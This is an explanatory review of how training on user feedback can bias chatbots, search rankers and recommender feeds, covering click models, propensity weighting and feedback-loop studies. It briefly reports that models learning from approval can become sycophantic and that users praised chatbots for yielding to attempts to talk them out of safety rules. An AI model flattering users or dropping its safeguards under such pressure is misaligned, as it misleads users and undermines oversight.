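# Whether training on user feedback biases deployed models, and what this means for objective data collection

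## How user feedback becomes training data, and what "bias" and "objective" mean here

Many software systems that rank, recommend, predict or write keep learning after release, because the companies that run them use records of user behavior to train the next version. A search engine records which results people click, a video site records which videos they watch to the end, and a chatbot company records which answers get a thumbs up. Here, user feedback means anything users do in response to a system's output that the operator records and can use for training.

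User feedback is cheap and plentiful, and it comes from people who use the product instead of from hired raters. But the previous version of the system determined what those people saw and could react to, and only some of them reacted, for their own reasons. A feedback loop occurs when a model's outputs affect the data on which it, or its successor, later trains. This raises the questions of whether such loops bias the models that companies deploy and whether anyone can collect objective data this way.

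### One turn of the cycle

A machine-learning model is a program with adjustable numbers, sometimes billions of them, that turns an input (a search query, a loan application, a question) into an output. Training adjusts those numbers so that the outputs match a set of examples more closely or earn a higher score. User feedback can supply the examples or the scores. Explicit feedback is a stated judgement, such as a star rating, a thumbs down, or a flag on an abusive comment. Implicit feedback is behaviour that somebody interprets as a judgement, such as a click, an edit left in place, or a rephrased question.

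Meta's paper *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a full feedback cycle in a live product, the Meta AI chatbot. Users can press and hold on a reply to attach a heart, and about one message in a thousand receives one. The researchers labelled each logged reply 1 if it had a heart and 0 if it did not. They assembled a million examples, raising the share of hearts to 10% so that the rare signal would not be lost, and trained a reward model on them. A reward model predicts which outputs people will approve of, and developers use its predictions to score another model during training.

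The next stage was preference training, in which developers adjust a language model towards outputs that people, or a model standing in for them, prefer. The language model wrote four candidate replies to a prompt, the reward model scored them, and Meta trained the language model on the highest-scoring one. Separate reward models for helpfulness and safety scored replies to other prompts in the same way. Meta then randomly assigned live users to one of three versions. The version with the most weight on hearts drew 28% more of them than a version trained without the heart score. Those hearts could then serve as labels for the next round.

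Feedback can be biased before anyone reacts, because users can only react to what the system shows them. They cannot give a heart to a reply that a chatbot did not write, or click on a film that a streaming service did not display. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) calls this exposure bias. A missing click may mean that the user had no interest, or only that the user never saw the item. Users also tend to look at and click higher-placed results regardless of relevance, which is called position bias. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), a survey of the field, links explicit ratings to selection bias, which arises because users choose what to rate.

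Few users give feedback, and those who do differ from those who don't. Google's in-house coding assistant has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on every reply. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from 372 developers and found ratings on about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. The researchers also had a language model judge the tone of each follow-up message, which gave a signal on about 8% of turns, roughly 7% negative and 1% positive. In another collection of chats, *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) puts positive feedback at 1.25% of user messages and attributes the low rate to satisfied users often just ending the conversation. Written reactions therefore over-represent complaints. Meta's hearts skew the other way, clustering in chats where users bond with the AI, ask for recommendations or work on personal writing. Users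 also often add one as a warm goodbye.

Even a clear reaction may be about something other than the quality of the response. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied two large collections of chatbot conversations and found users praising the model for going along with improper requests. In one collection, many of the praised exchanges were attempts to talk the model out of its safety rules, and the praise was meant to encourage it. Users also seldom reward refusals, even correct ones, so Meta's reward model sometimes penalized valid refusals, and filtering the training data barely helped. *WildReward* (2026), a project that built a reward model from real chats, corrected only about 572 labels in which users had complained about a justified refusal, and this clearly improved the reward model's results on safety tests.

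User approval is also an unreliable sign of correctness. Nam and colleagues point out that a developer may be annoyed by a right answer they do not understand, or pleased with a plausible one with a subtle mistake. A model that learns from approval can therefore learn sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement.

Developers then have to turn the reaction into a number, and they do this in incompatible ways. Meta coded the absence of a heart as 0, the value its scheme reserves for negative feedback. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a language model reads the user's written reaction and scores the assistant's attempt 100, 80, 20 or 0, but it doesn't score silence, sarcasm or thanks for mere effort. *WildReward* treats a relevant follow-up question as a sign of engagement, so its developers moved about 12,310 reactions from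 the neutral class to the positive one, which enlarged the positive class by 29%. Liu and colleagues count a request for information missing from the last answer as negative feedback. The same follow-up question could therefore make a model more likely to repeat its previous answer in one project and less likely to in another.

Developers also choose how much weight to give each kind of response. Merril and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, reported from internal documents that Facebook's ranking algorithm began in 2017 to count an emoji reaction as five likes. The ranking code of the social network X, described in PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, predicts 15 kinds of response, from replies and reposts to blocks and reports, and combines the predictions into one weighted score. Both formulas rank posts rather than label training data, but they involve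 the same choice of weights.

Automated coding also makes mistakes. The tone classifier at Google matched the human label in 75% of the messages the researchers checked. On fully annotated conversations, the best prompt Liu and colleagues tried was right 55% of the time with only three possible labels (positive, negative and no feedback).

Each of these distortions can enter in a single cycle. It is harder to find out whether they grow over many cycles, because most studies train and test a model only once. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, screened 347 papers and found only 24 that tested a remedy over repeated retraining, in simulation or on live users. All but two concerned recommender systems, so there is much less evidence about remedies for other kinds of models.

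### Statistical bias and group bias

Researchers use the word "bias" for two things. Statistical bias is a systematic gap between what the data suggest on average and the true value. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, contrasts it with random error, which may distort any single observation but balances out on average. Collecting more data of the same kind reduces random error but not statistical bias. Group bias is a systematic difference in how a model treats or describes groups of people. It can arise without prejudice among the developers, for instance when an institution follows existing rules that favour some groups.

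A system can present groups differently without being statistically biased, and vice versa. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, describe an image search for "CEO". In 2018, women headed 5% of Fortune 500 companies. If 5% of the faces on a results page were women's, the page would represent those companies without statistical bias, but it would present women and men very differently and might reinforce a stereotype. An even split would present them alike but overstate the share of women by 45 percentage points. Google has raised the proportion of women in these results. Whether that made the page more or less biased depends on the page's purpose, which fits the view of Maghool and Ceravolo (2026), in *The Gold in Bias*, that bias has meaning only relative to a goal or reference someone has chosen.

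Whether more data will fix a bias also depends on the source of the bias. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces. She narrows the gap by collecting more photographs of women. Her colleague has a model that predicts job candidates' suitability from human ratings, and it scores women lower. Collecting more ratings of women doesn't help him, because the problem is in the ratings themselves. User feedback can both include too few responses from some people and measure the wrong thing. More feedback of the same kind won't fix a wrong measure, and it will help with missing people only if they start to respond.

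### Where a loop feeds back

Retraining is the most obvious way a model's decisions feed back into it, but there are others. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 27 papers and sorts feedback loops into five types, according to which part of the decision system a decision alters. Its definition includes decisions that change the people concerned even if nobody retrains the model. If somebody does retrain it, all five types can affect the training data.

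They link each type to a kind of bias, using Suresh and Guttag's terms. Representation bias means the data contain too little about part of the population. Measurement bias means the recorded facts are poor stand-ins for what one wants to know. Historical bias means the data reflect a world shaped by unfair treatment, even if they describe that world perfectly accurately.

| Type of loop | What the decision changes | Everyday example | Bias it can affect |
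|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes to the system at all | A voice assistant misunderstands non-native speakers, and they stop using it | Representation |
| Individual | What a person is actually like | A news feed promotes certain articles and shifts the reader's opinion | Historical |
| Feature | The recorded facts about a person | A borrower repays a loan, and their credit score rises | Measurement |
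| ML model | Which cases enter the training data | Hiring software learns about the skills only of candidates who got the job | Representation |
| Outcome | The result that the model tried to predict | A lender charges a "risky" borrower more interest, which makes default more likely | Measurement |

The "ML model" loop (ML stands for machine learning) is closest to the cycle described above. It exists only if the model's decision affects which cases enter the training data. If a company adds every case to its training set whatever the model decided, there is no such loop, however often the company retrains. Recommender systems meet this condition, since only recommended items can receive feedback. Stoecker and colleagues add that when the same feedback goes into the test data, the test becomes biased too and may fail to reveal the problem.

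Several feedback loops can run at once. A lender's decisions can change who applies, how creditworthy people are, what credit scores they have, whether they repay, and which loans the lender learns from. People may also respond strategically, which Pagan and colleagues call an adversarial loop. For example, an applicant might open several credit lines to improve their score without becoming better able to repay.

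A feedback loop does not always make bias worse. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform with 1,000 users in two groups and one item to recommend. In most runs, one group was on average more interested in the item than the other, and the system recommended it to users whose predicted chance of interest was above one half. When users left after receiving no recommendation, and newcomers tended to come from whichever group was already larger, the less interested group fell from 504 members to 89 within 10,000 steps. When the recommendation itself made a click more or less likely, the predictions of an initially unbiased model ended up off by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

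The feature loop did the opposite. That run began with the system underestimating one group's interest by 0.2, and the error disappeared as accurate new observations came in. With the ML model loop, errors soon disappeared for the more interested group but lasted much longer for the other, because the system rarely showed those users the item and so rarely learned about them. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, such as the rule in one run that every recommendation strengthens a user's interest. They show that feedback loops can have these effects, but not how often they do in real systems.

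### Three meanings of "objective data"

Maghool and Ceravolo note that dataset labels often do not represent objective truth, although people evaluating AI systems commonly assume they do. Schwartz and colleagues warn of a "fallacy of objectivity" when developers represent complex human behaviour as numbers and strip away its context. A logged value of 80 or 1 looks like a measurement even if it began as someone's guess about what a user meant.

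"Objective data" can mean at least three things. It can mean data that the model being trained did not influence, either in which cases they cover or in what they record. It can mean data that different observers agree on. Or it can mean data that accurately record a fact that does not depend on anyone's judgement.

In the Google study, two of the researchers separately labelled a sample of developers' messages as positive, negative or neutral, and they largely agreed (0.72 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Their agreement made the labels objective in one sense, but the labels were not independent of the assistant, because each message was a reply to something it had written. Two people can also agree perfectly about a developer's tone without knowing whether the assistant's code worked, which is a matter of fact.

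## Search engines that learn from clicks

A search engine's ranking model scores each candidate result for a query and lists the results from highest score to lowest. Training the model requires examples of which results suit which queries. A company can pay assessors to grade results, but this is expensive, and assessors have to guess what the person behind a query wanted. For some kinds of search, such as people searching their own files, outsiders can't do the grading at all. Clicks avoid these problems, so Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel developed a way to learn from clicks without also learning the position bias in them (*Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, 2016).

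### What a click records

Before clicking a result, a user has to notice it and then decide, usually from its title and a short extract, that it looks relevant. The position-based click model treats these as two separate steps:

P(click) = P(examined | position) × P(relevant | query, result)

The position-based click model assumes that the chance a user examines a result depends only on its position, and that the chance the user finds it relevant depends only on the query and the result. In this model a click is good evidence of relevance, because users click only results they have examined and found relevant. A missing click is ambiguous, because the user may have examined the result and found it irrelevant, or may never have examined it.

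Suppose result A, in first place, is relevant to 40% of the people who type a query, and result B, in second place, is relevant to 60%. Everyone examines the first result and half of them also examine the second. Over 1,000 searches, A gets 1,000 × 1.0 × 0.4 = 400 clicks and B gets 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 300. Naive training, which treats clicks as a direct measure of relevance, therefore keeps the worse result on top. Retraining never corrects the mistake, because the next 1,000 searches produce the same 400 and 300 clicks. More data doesn't help either, because a million searches would give 400,000 and 300,000. According to *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025), a result's position can affect its chance of a click more than its relevance does.

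An older remedy was to treat each click as a preference for that result over the ones the user had skipped above it. Joachims and colleagues report that these preferences are accurate, but they can only contradict the order on the page. A click on the third result is evidence that it should move up, but no click can be evidence that the first result belongs where it is. Models trained on these preferences tended to reverse the ranking unless engineers added further rules.

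### Weighting clicks by the chance of being seen

Inverse propensity weighting divides each result's clicks by its propensity, the probability that a user examined the result. B's propensity is 0.5, so its 300 clicks become 600, while A's 400 clicks stay at 400. B now ranks above A, and the totals match the number of searchers in 1,000 who would find each result relevant.

Joachims and colleagues turned this idea into a way of scoring any ranking, including one that no user has seen. For a single search, let r(d) be 1 if result d is relevant to the user and 0 if it is not. They measure how bad a ranking is by adding up the positions of the relevant results:

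loss = Σ rank(d) × r(d)

A lower sum is better, because it means the relevant results are nearer the top. Nobody can compute this sum directly, since the company doesn't know r(d) for results the user never examined. The estimator uses only the clicked results:

estimated loss = Σ (over clicked results) rank(d) / p(d)

Here rank(d) is the result's position in the new ranking, and p(d) is the propensity at the position where the user originally clicked it.

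This estimate is right on average. To see why, let o(d) be 1 if the user examined d and 0 otherwise. A click happens exactly when o(d) and r(d) are both 1, so the estimate equals the sum, over all results, of o(d) × r(d) × rank(d) / p(d). The average value of o(d) is p(d), by the definition of propensity, so the two cancel on average and leave the sum of r(d) × rank(d), which is the true loss. Results without clicks drop out of the formula, so the company doesn't have to interpret missing clicks.

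The proof requires every relevant result to have some chance of being seen, because a result with a propensity of zero gets no clicks, and no weight can make up for that. The company must also know the propensities, and the propensities must depend only on things it has recorded.

If the propensities are wrong, the correction can fail without any visible sign. Suppose the company believes that 80% of users examine the second place, when only 50% do. B's clicks then count for 300/0.8 = 375, which is still below A's 400, so the worse result stays on top. Any estimate below 0.75 would put these two results in the right order, but one that is much too low would overrate B. At 0.25, B's clicks would count for 1,200, and B would outrank even a first-place result that every user found relevant.

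Joachims and colleagues found the same asymmetry when they simulated clicks with position bias and noise. They used a public Yahoo dataset of queries with graded results, so they knew the true relevance. Their training method still did better than naive training when it assumed propensities that were too high for the lower positions, but assuming propensities that were too low could do harm.

The simulations also showed the difference between random error and statistical bias. With naive training, additional clicks barely helped. With the correction, the model kept improving as clicks were added and approached one trained on the full set of grades. But when there were few clicks, naive training did better. The correction counts a click at a position with a propensity of 0.1 ten times, so a few chance clicks far down the page can distort a small dataset. Engineers often set a minimum propensity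 to limit these weights, which reduces random error but brings back some bias.

### Measuring propensities

A company can measure how much position matters by moving a result and comparing its clicks in each place. Joachims and colleagues proposed swapping the top result with a lower one in a small share of searches. Suppose result A gets 400 clicks per 1,000 searches in first place and 200 in second. Its relevance is the same in both places, so the ratio, 0.5, is the propensity of second place relative to first. Ratios are enough, because multiplying every propensity by the same number leaves the order of the results unchanged. The swaps are a form of exploration traffic, a small share of cases in which the system shows something at random to learn. They give some users a slightly worse page.

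The researchers tried the whole procedure on a live search engine for scientific articles. For seven days the engine swapped the top result with one from a random position among the first 21. The estimated propensities fell with position to about 0.12. They then trained two models, one with the correction and one without, on some 7,200 clicks collected over 21 days under the engine's existing hand-tuned ranking.

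To compare two rankings, the engine merged them into a single list, so that neither got all the best positions, and recorded which ranking's results drew more clicks. The corrected model won 87 comparisons against the hand-tuned ranking, lost 48 and tied 83. It won 95 against the naively trained model, lost 60 and tied 102. Differences this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.001 and p = 0.006). The test was small and covered one specialised search engine, but the results came from real users' clicks.

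Some companies can avoid deliberate swaps. At eBay, the same item moves up and down the results for the same query as its popularity changes and other items sell. Aslanyan and Porwal (2019), in *Position Bias Estimation for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank in eCommerce Search*, used four months of logs to estimate propensities from these natural movements. They needed each item's relevance to stay constant while its position changed, so they excluded auctions, whose appeal depends on the current bid and time remaining, and any item whose price had changed.

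Their method estimated propensities down to position 500, while earlier estimates had stopped at around 20. This matters in online shopping, where people scroll much further than they do in web search. Models that used the propensities beat an uncorrected one on eBay's offline measures. However, other causes can make an item both rise in the list and attract more clicks. If an item suddenly becomes fashionable, for instance, the method would attribute some of the extra clicks to its new position.

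### Trust in the top result

The position-based model assumes that position affects only whether people look. Users also tend to believe that a search engine puts good results first, and they click top results even when the title and extract suggest a poor match. This is called trust bias. Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, describe it with a longer formula:

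P(click) = P(examined) × [ε⁺ × P(relevant) + ε⁻ × (1 − P(relevant))]

Here ε⁺ is the chance that a user clicks a relevant result after examining it, and ε⁻ is the chance that they click an irrelevant one by mistake. Both can vary by position.

Joachims and colleagues proved that the weighted estimate still favours the right ranking if mistaken clicks are equally likely at every position. Trust bias violates this condition because it makes mistaken clicks more likely at the top.

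In the example, suppose that 40% of the users who examine A and have no use for it click it anyway, while nobody makes this mistake with the result in second place. A now gets 400 + 0.4 × 600 = 640 clicks. B still gets 300, which the correction doubles to 600, so A stays on top even though the company knows the propensities exactly.

Changing A's weight doesn't solve this, because the right weight depends on the relevance the company is trying to measure. Multiplying A's 640 clicks by 0.625 would give the right answer of 400, but a first-place result relevant to only 10% of searchers would get 100 + 0.4 × 900 = 460 clicks and need a multiplier of about 0.22. Vardasbi and colleagues used this dependence to prove that, outside special cases, no form of inverse propensity weighting can remove trust bias.

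They solve this by subtracting the clicks a result would get even if nobody found it relevant, then dividing. In first place, such a result would get 400 mistaken clicks per 1,000 searches, and subtracting these from A's 640 leaves 240. Relevance raises the chance of a click in first place from 0.4 to 1, so dividing 240 by the difference, 0.6, gives the correct 400.

With simulated clicks, this method came closer to the best possible ranking than earlier methods did, but a company that uses it has to estimate two numbers for each position instead of one. An incomplete correction can also help. Before this proof, Google researchers had tried a weighting scheme for trust bias that improved rankings in searches of email and other personal documents, even though the proof shows that the scheme cannot be unbiased.

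### The test on Baidu's logs

In most tests of these methods, researchers generate the clicks with the same click model that the correction assumes, which gives the correction its best chance of success. Zou, Mao and colleagues made a harder test possible with *A Large Scale Search Dataset for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2022), which released logs of 1.2 billion search sessions from the Chinese search engine Baidu. For testing, experts graded 397,572 query-document pairs on a five-step scale from "bad" to "perfect".

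Zou and colleagues compared naive training with four corrections, including inverse propensity weighting. They scored the top ten results by discounted cumulative gain (DCG), which gives each document points for its grade, with fewer points for the same grade lower in the ranking. Naive training scored 6.17, and the corrections scored between 6.18 and 6.24. The gaps were smaller than the variation between repeated runs of the naive model.

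One method, the dual learning algorithm, estimates propensities and relevance together. It did help with common queries, raising the score for the top three results from 3.96 to 4.23, but made almost no difference on rare ones. Zou and colleagues suggested that real users behave in more complicated ways than the click model allows. They also suggested that clicks on a search engine that already works well may be less biased than the methods assume, which would make the methods overcorrect.

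Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, went back over the data and the code and found serious problems:

- Putting the test documents in random order scored about 6.69, which was better than every model in the original comparison.
- The propensities came ready-made from a software toolkit. Nobody had estimated them from Baidu's own clicks.
- More than 20% of the entries in the logs had no real content. Some were boxes headed "what other people searched", and others had only a dash for a title.
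- Nearly all of the methods scored each document separately, so the comparison left out versions that learn from the whole list.

They removed the placeholders, estimated position bias from Baidu's data and trained their own language model to represent the documents. They then retested the corrections with several training objectives, which measure how wrong a model's current ranking is. One correction, a two-tower model, uses separate components for relevance and for the effect of position. The table gives DCG for the top ten results, averaged over five runs.

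| What the model learns from | Naive | With a correction |
|---|---|---|
| Each document separately | 7.55 | 7.44 (inverse propensity weighting), 7.64 (two-tower), 7.66 (regression EM) |
| The whole list | 7.84 | 7.89 (inverse propensity weighting), 7.89 (dual learning algorithm) |
| Pairs of documents, weighted by their effect on the ranking | 8.23 | 8.22 (pairwise debiasing) |

The choice of training objective mattered much more than the correction. When the researchers built corrections into the training of the language model itself, the results varied more, but the best score, 8.48, still came from a model trained without a correction. Adding inverse propensity weighting to that model lowered its score to 7.45.

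The data did contain position bias. Four ways of estimating it gave similar results, with a steep drop from the top of the page. Every correction whose click prediction Hager and colleagues could measure also predicted clicks better than naive training did. But better click prediction did not reliably lead to rankings that the experts would grade more highly.

A mismatch between the training and test data may be part of the explanation. Users almost never go beyond the first page, so the logs mostly contain the ten results that Baidu had already ranked highest. The graded test set also includes documents from as far down as position 990, and experts graded more than half of the test documents "bad". The click data therefore contains few examples of the bad documents that a model must rank low. This would fit the reanalysis's finding that BM25, a decades-old formula that matches words and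 uses no clicks, scored 9.54, higher than any of the click-trained models.

But BM25's lead depends on what information the models receive. In *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation*, Yu, Bi and colleagues (2025) gave their models a relevance score from a stronger language model, and then even naive training beat BM25. They still found no consistent gain from methods that correct only for position. On a version of DCG that runs from 0 to 1, naive training scored 0.495, inverse propensity weighting 0.493 and the dual learning algorithm 0.495.

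Yu and colleagues, some of whom work at Baidu, also found one way real users depart from the click model. Among sessions with at least one click, about two-thirds had exactly one and only 1.2% had more than two, although most of the results on a page were relevant. People stop when they have what they need, so a user may see a relevant result and not click it, which cannot happen in the position-based model.

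Yu and colleagues also trained models only on sessions with a single click. Clicks on the first and fourth results made better training data than clicks on the second and third. They suspect this is because a phone screen shows about three results at a time, so someone who scrolls down to the fourth has probably rejected the first three. A correction that accounts for such stopping behaviour scored 0.502, a small but statistically significant gain over naive training.

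The expert grades might also be the wrong measure. Baidu's experts followed an 80-page guideline, which Zou and colleagues acknowledge doesn't suit every query. It generally ranks up-to-date documents above authoritative ones, but people with medical questions may care more about correctness. Hager and colleagues add that experts grade each document without the user's context, which may include a particular task and earlier searches. If users and experts want different things, a correction could recover what users want without improving scores based on the expert grades.

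This objection weakens the case against the corrections, but it doesn't show that they worked. A model can get better at predicting clicks by learning that people click at the top of the page, even if its estimates of relevance have not improved. A live comparison on Baidu, like the one on the scientific search engine, would be more informative, but it would not settle whether users or experts are the better judges.

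### When clicks cannot separate position from relevance

In the example, the company needed to know that half of the users examine second place. If it had never moved A or B, it could not work this out from the clicks alone. The 400 and 300 clicks fit the true explanation, that half the users examine second place and 60% find B relevant, but they fit equally well if everyone examines second place and only 30% find B relevant. More searches with the same ranking would not show which explanation is correct.

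Statisticians call a model identifiable if enough data would leave only one possible set of values for its unknown quantities. In *Identifiability Matters*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed that relevance cannot always be inferred from clicks. The positions on the page must be linked by results that have appeared in more than one of them. If one result has appeared in both first and second place, and another in both second and third, the company can compare all three positions. If no result has ever moved between the top five places and the next five, the company cannot compare the two groups, however many clicks it collects.

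Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, extended this result to two-tower models, which researchers have described using at YouTube, Airbnb and Yandex. One component, the relevance tower, gives each result a number based on its content. The other, the bias tower, gives a number to its position and sometimes to other circumstances, such as the type of device. The model adds the two and converts the sum into a probability:

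P(click) = σ(position score + relevance score)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. During training, the model learns both scores from clicks. When serving users, the company uses only the relevance score. It hopes the bias tower has captured the effect of position, leaving the relevance score free of it.

But if some results have appeared only in second place, the model could raise the score for second place by 1 and lower the relevance scores of all those results by 1 without changing any prediction. Swapping results between positions prevents this, because a result has to keep the same relevance score wherever it appears.

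Hager and colleagues proved that swaps are not always necessary. Most models calculate relevance from features, such as how well a document's words match the query. If a model gives similar documents similar scores, similar documents that have appeared in different positions can substitute for a single document that moved between positions.

In simulations with a fixed ranking, models that used features recovered the true position bias. A model with a separate relevance score for each pair of query and document recovered it only after the researchers introduced swaps into the ranking. The conditions were ideal, with a million sessions and users who behaved exactly as the model assumed. In practice, each additional feature makes close matches between documents rarer, and a very flexible network can give two similar documents quite different scores.

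They also looked at the effect of the logging policy, the model that decided what to show when the company collected the data. Earlier work, including *Towards Disentangling Relevance and Bias in Unbiased Learning to Rank* (Zhang and Bendersky, 2023), had suggested that the better the old ranking was at putting relevant results on top, the worse the two-tower models trained on its clicks became. If this held generally, each improvement to a search engine would make it harder to train the next version.

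Hager and colleagues found that a good logging policy (the ranking used when the clicks were collected) does not by itself bias a model trained on those clicks. If the clicks contain enough information to separate the effects of position and relevance, and the model can describe users' behaviour correctly, the model reaches the same estimates whichever ranking was used. The estimates become biased when the model makes systematic errors that correlate with where that ranking placed results.

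For example, an old ranking might favour recent news articles, and users might click on them more because they are recent. If the new model has no information about dates, it can't fully explain the clicks on the top results from their content. It can wrongly attribute the extra clicks to position and then underrate those articles. The researchers produced this kind of error by giving the old ranking 136 features and the new model only 100 of them. The estimates of position bias were wrong, and they got worse as the old ranking became less random.

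Part of the pattern in earlier studies came from how researchers set up their simulations. To imitate an excellent search engine, they sorted documents by the experts' grades, so the old ranking contained information that no model could work out from the available features. When Hager and colleagues instead used a ranking model trained on those features, most of the decline disappeared. Real companies can still run into the problem, for instance if a past ranking followed unwritten business rules.

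Fixing the model is the best remedy, but it isn't always possible. Hager and colleagues also tested a correction for documents having appeared mostly in certain positions. It weights each observation by one over the probability that the old ranking would put that document in that position, whereas the earlier correction weights clicks by the chance that a user looked. In the simulations, the new weighting removed the additional error due to the old ranking, as long as that ranking had included some randomness. It did nothing when the ranking was completely fixed, because documents had no chance of appearing anywhere else. The errors from the model's own shortcomings remained in either case.

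Engineers still have to find out whether their own logs contain enough variation, a question Hager and colleagues left for later work. In 2026 Fris and Hager published a paper on diagnosing identifiability in two-tower models, which *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User* (2026) cites. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) instead infers distributions for relevance and bias from users' interactions. A range of plausible values can be more useful than a single number here, since 400 and 300 clicks from a ranking that never changed could mean that B is better than A, equally good or worse.

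## Recommendation feeds that learn from what they chose to show

A search engine returns a list of results for a typed request, but people who open a video app or a social network usually type nothing. A model picks a few items from an enormous catalogue, and the user reacts to those or leaves. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes how this works on one of the largest short-video platforms. A first stage narrows billions of videos to hundreds, a ranking model orders them, and a last stage assembles the feed. A video that never gets through the first stage receives no views, likes or complaints.

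Inverse propensity weighting can't correct for a video that has no chance of being shown, because its propensity is zero. The corrections used for search also treat relevance as fixed and clicks as a biased measure of it, but months of watching a feed may change what a person likes.

### From exposure to engagement to retraining

A feed's model typically learns to predict engagement, such as likes, replies and long views. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting a post and lingering on it for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). Such a platform favours the posts with the best predicted engagement, logs what users do with them, and trains the next model on the logs.

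Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, give a small example. One person likes drama and horror films, and another likes drama and science fiction. By chance, the system starts by recommending a drama to both. Both rate it highly, so the retrained model recommends more dramas, which they also rate highly. Every rating is sincere and every prediction is correct, yet the system treats the two people as having the same taste, when their ratings of a single science fiction film could have shown the difference.

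The error arises because developers usually pool the ratings from all rounds as if each round were a separate sample, although the early ratings determined which films people could rate later. Krauth and colleagues show that pooling gives biased estimates of taste unless every recommendation was random.

### Popularity that feeds on itself

In a 2006 experiment called Music Lab, Salganik, Dodds and Watts tested how much a song's success can depend on early popularity alone. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* describes their website, where 14,341 participants, most of them from a site for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how many earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second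 group into eight "worlds". Each world started with no downloads and kept its own counts, so the same songs could gain popularity independently in each.

The researchers measured each song's quality by its share of downloads among people who saw no download counts. Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in that group, and a song's success differed more between worlds than between random halves of that group. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

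In the experiment's first run, each participant saw the songs in a random arrangement, so only the download counts could influence people. In the second, the page listed the songs from most to least downloaded, and both inequality and unpredictability increased. That page was in effect a simple recommender system that updated after every download, and it added position bias to the influence of the counts.

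A real platform has only one history, so its operator can't look up how a song would have done in the other seven worlds. Stoecker and colleagues point out that popularity loops can be useful, because they may bring a good item to more people. But download counts alone can't show whether an item became popular through its quality or through the system.

### Simulations of repeated retraining

Music Lab had no personalized recommendations. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated their effects in communities of 100 users, with ten new items at every step. They tested four common kinds of recommender, based on popularity, item attributes, social ties, or matrix factorization, which infers tastes from patterns in past choices. They compared these with random recommendations and ideal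 ones that used each person's true preferences. In one version, the systems trained once after 50 steps and ran for 50 more. In the other, they first trained after ten steps and retrained at every step for the remaining 90.

The researchers measured how alike two users' choices were by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. Two people with ten items each and five in common would score 5/15, or about 0.33. They compared users' scores with those under ideal recommendations, since people with similar tastes should overlap to some extent.

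After a single round of training, overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. With repeated training, all four recommenders pushed overlap above that level, and it kept growing with each cycle. Utility, the value of the items users chose, did not increase correspondingly. The choices of users with lower utility had generally become more like those of their nearest neighbour.

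Tastes never change in this simulation, so only behaviour becomes more alike. The result depends heavily on how much the ranking influences people. Each user picks the item with the highest value of

rank^(−0.8) × known appeal

where rank is the item's place in the recommended list. Tenth place multiplies an item's appeal by about 0.16, so a user would take the first item over a tenth-place item that they knew to be six times as appealing. The researchers got similar results with other formulas for the effect of rank. But some effect is necessary, because users who ignored the ranking would make the same choices under every recommender. Users also have to choose exactly one item at every step, and can't respond to a poor list by closing the app.

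Chaney and colleagues warn that testing a new recommender on old logs can also give misleading results. MovieLens, a film site whose public datasets many researchers use, recommends films by finding patterns across users' ratings. A new algorithm that works the same way will probably look better on MovieLens data than it really is.

A newer simulation, *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), started from the real purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening records of 366 users of the music site Last.fm. The researchers retrained the recommenders periodically and varied how often people followed a recommendation instead of choosing for themselves. At the end of the simulation, people who followed recommendations more often could appear to have more varied consumption. But when the researchers held that rate constant and tracked consumption over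 time, individual variety fell with every recommender they tested. Overall demand often became more concentrated on popular items, though this depended on the recommender and the dataset.

Some of this narrowing may come from the simulated users. When they chose for themselves, 80% of the items they considered were already popular or in their own history.

### Engagement and what users say they want

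Even a perfect correction for exposure would only recover what people engage with, which may not be what they want to see. Milli and colleagues compared the two on Twitter in February 2023, with 806 users in the United States. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had picked for each person, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about each tweet, in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

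The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations (a unit based on how much the answers varied for the chronological feed), and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. Participants wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more overall, by 0.06, but wanted its political tweets less than the chronological ones, by 0.18. Twitter's internal experiments had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the site, so for political tweets, engagement was a poor measure of what people said they wanted.

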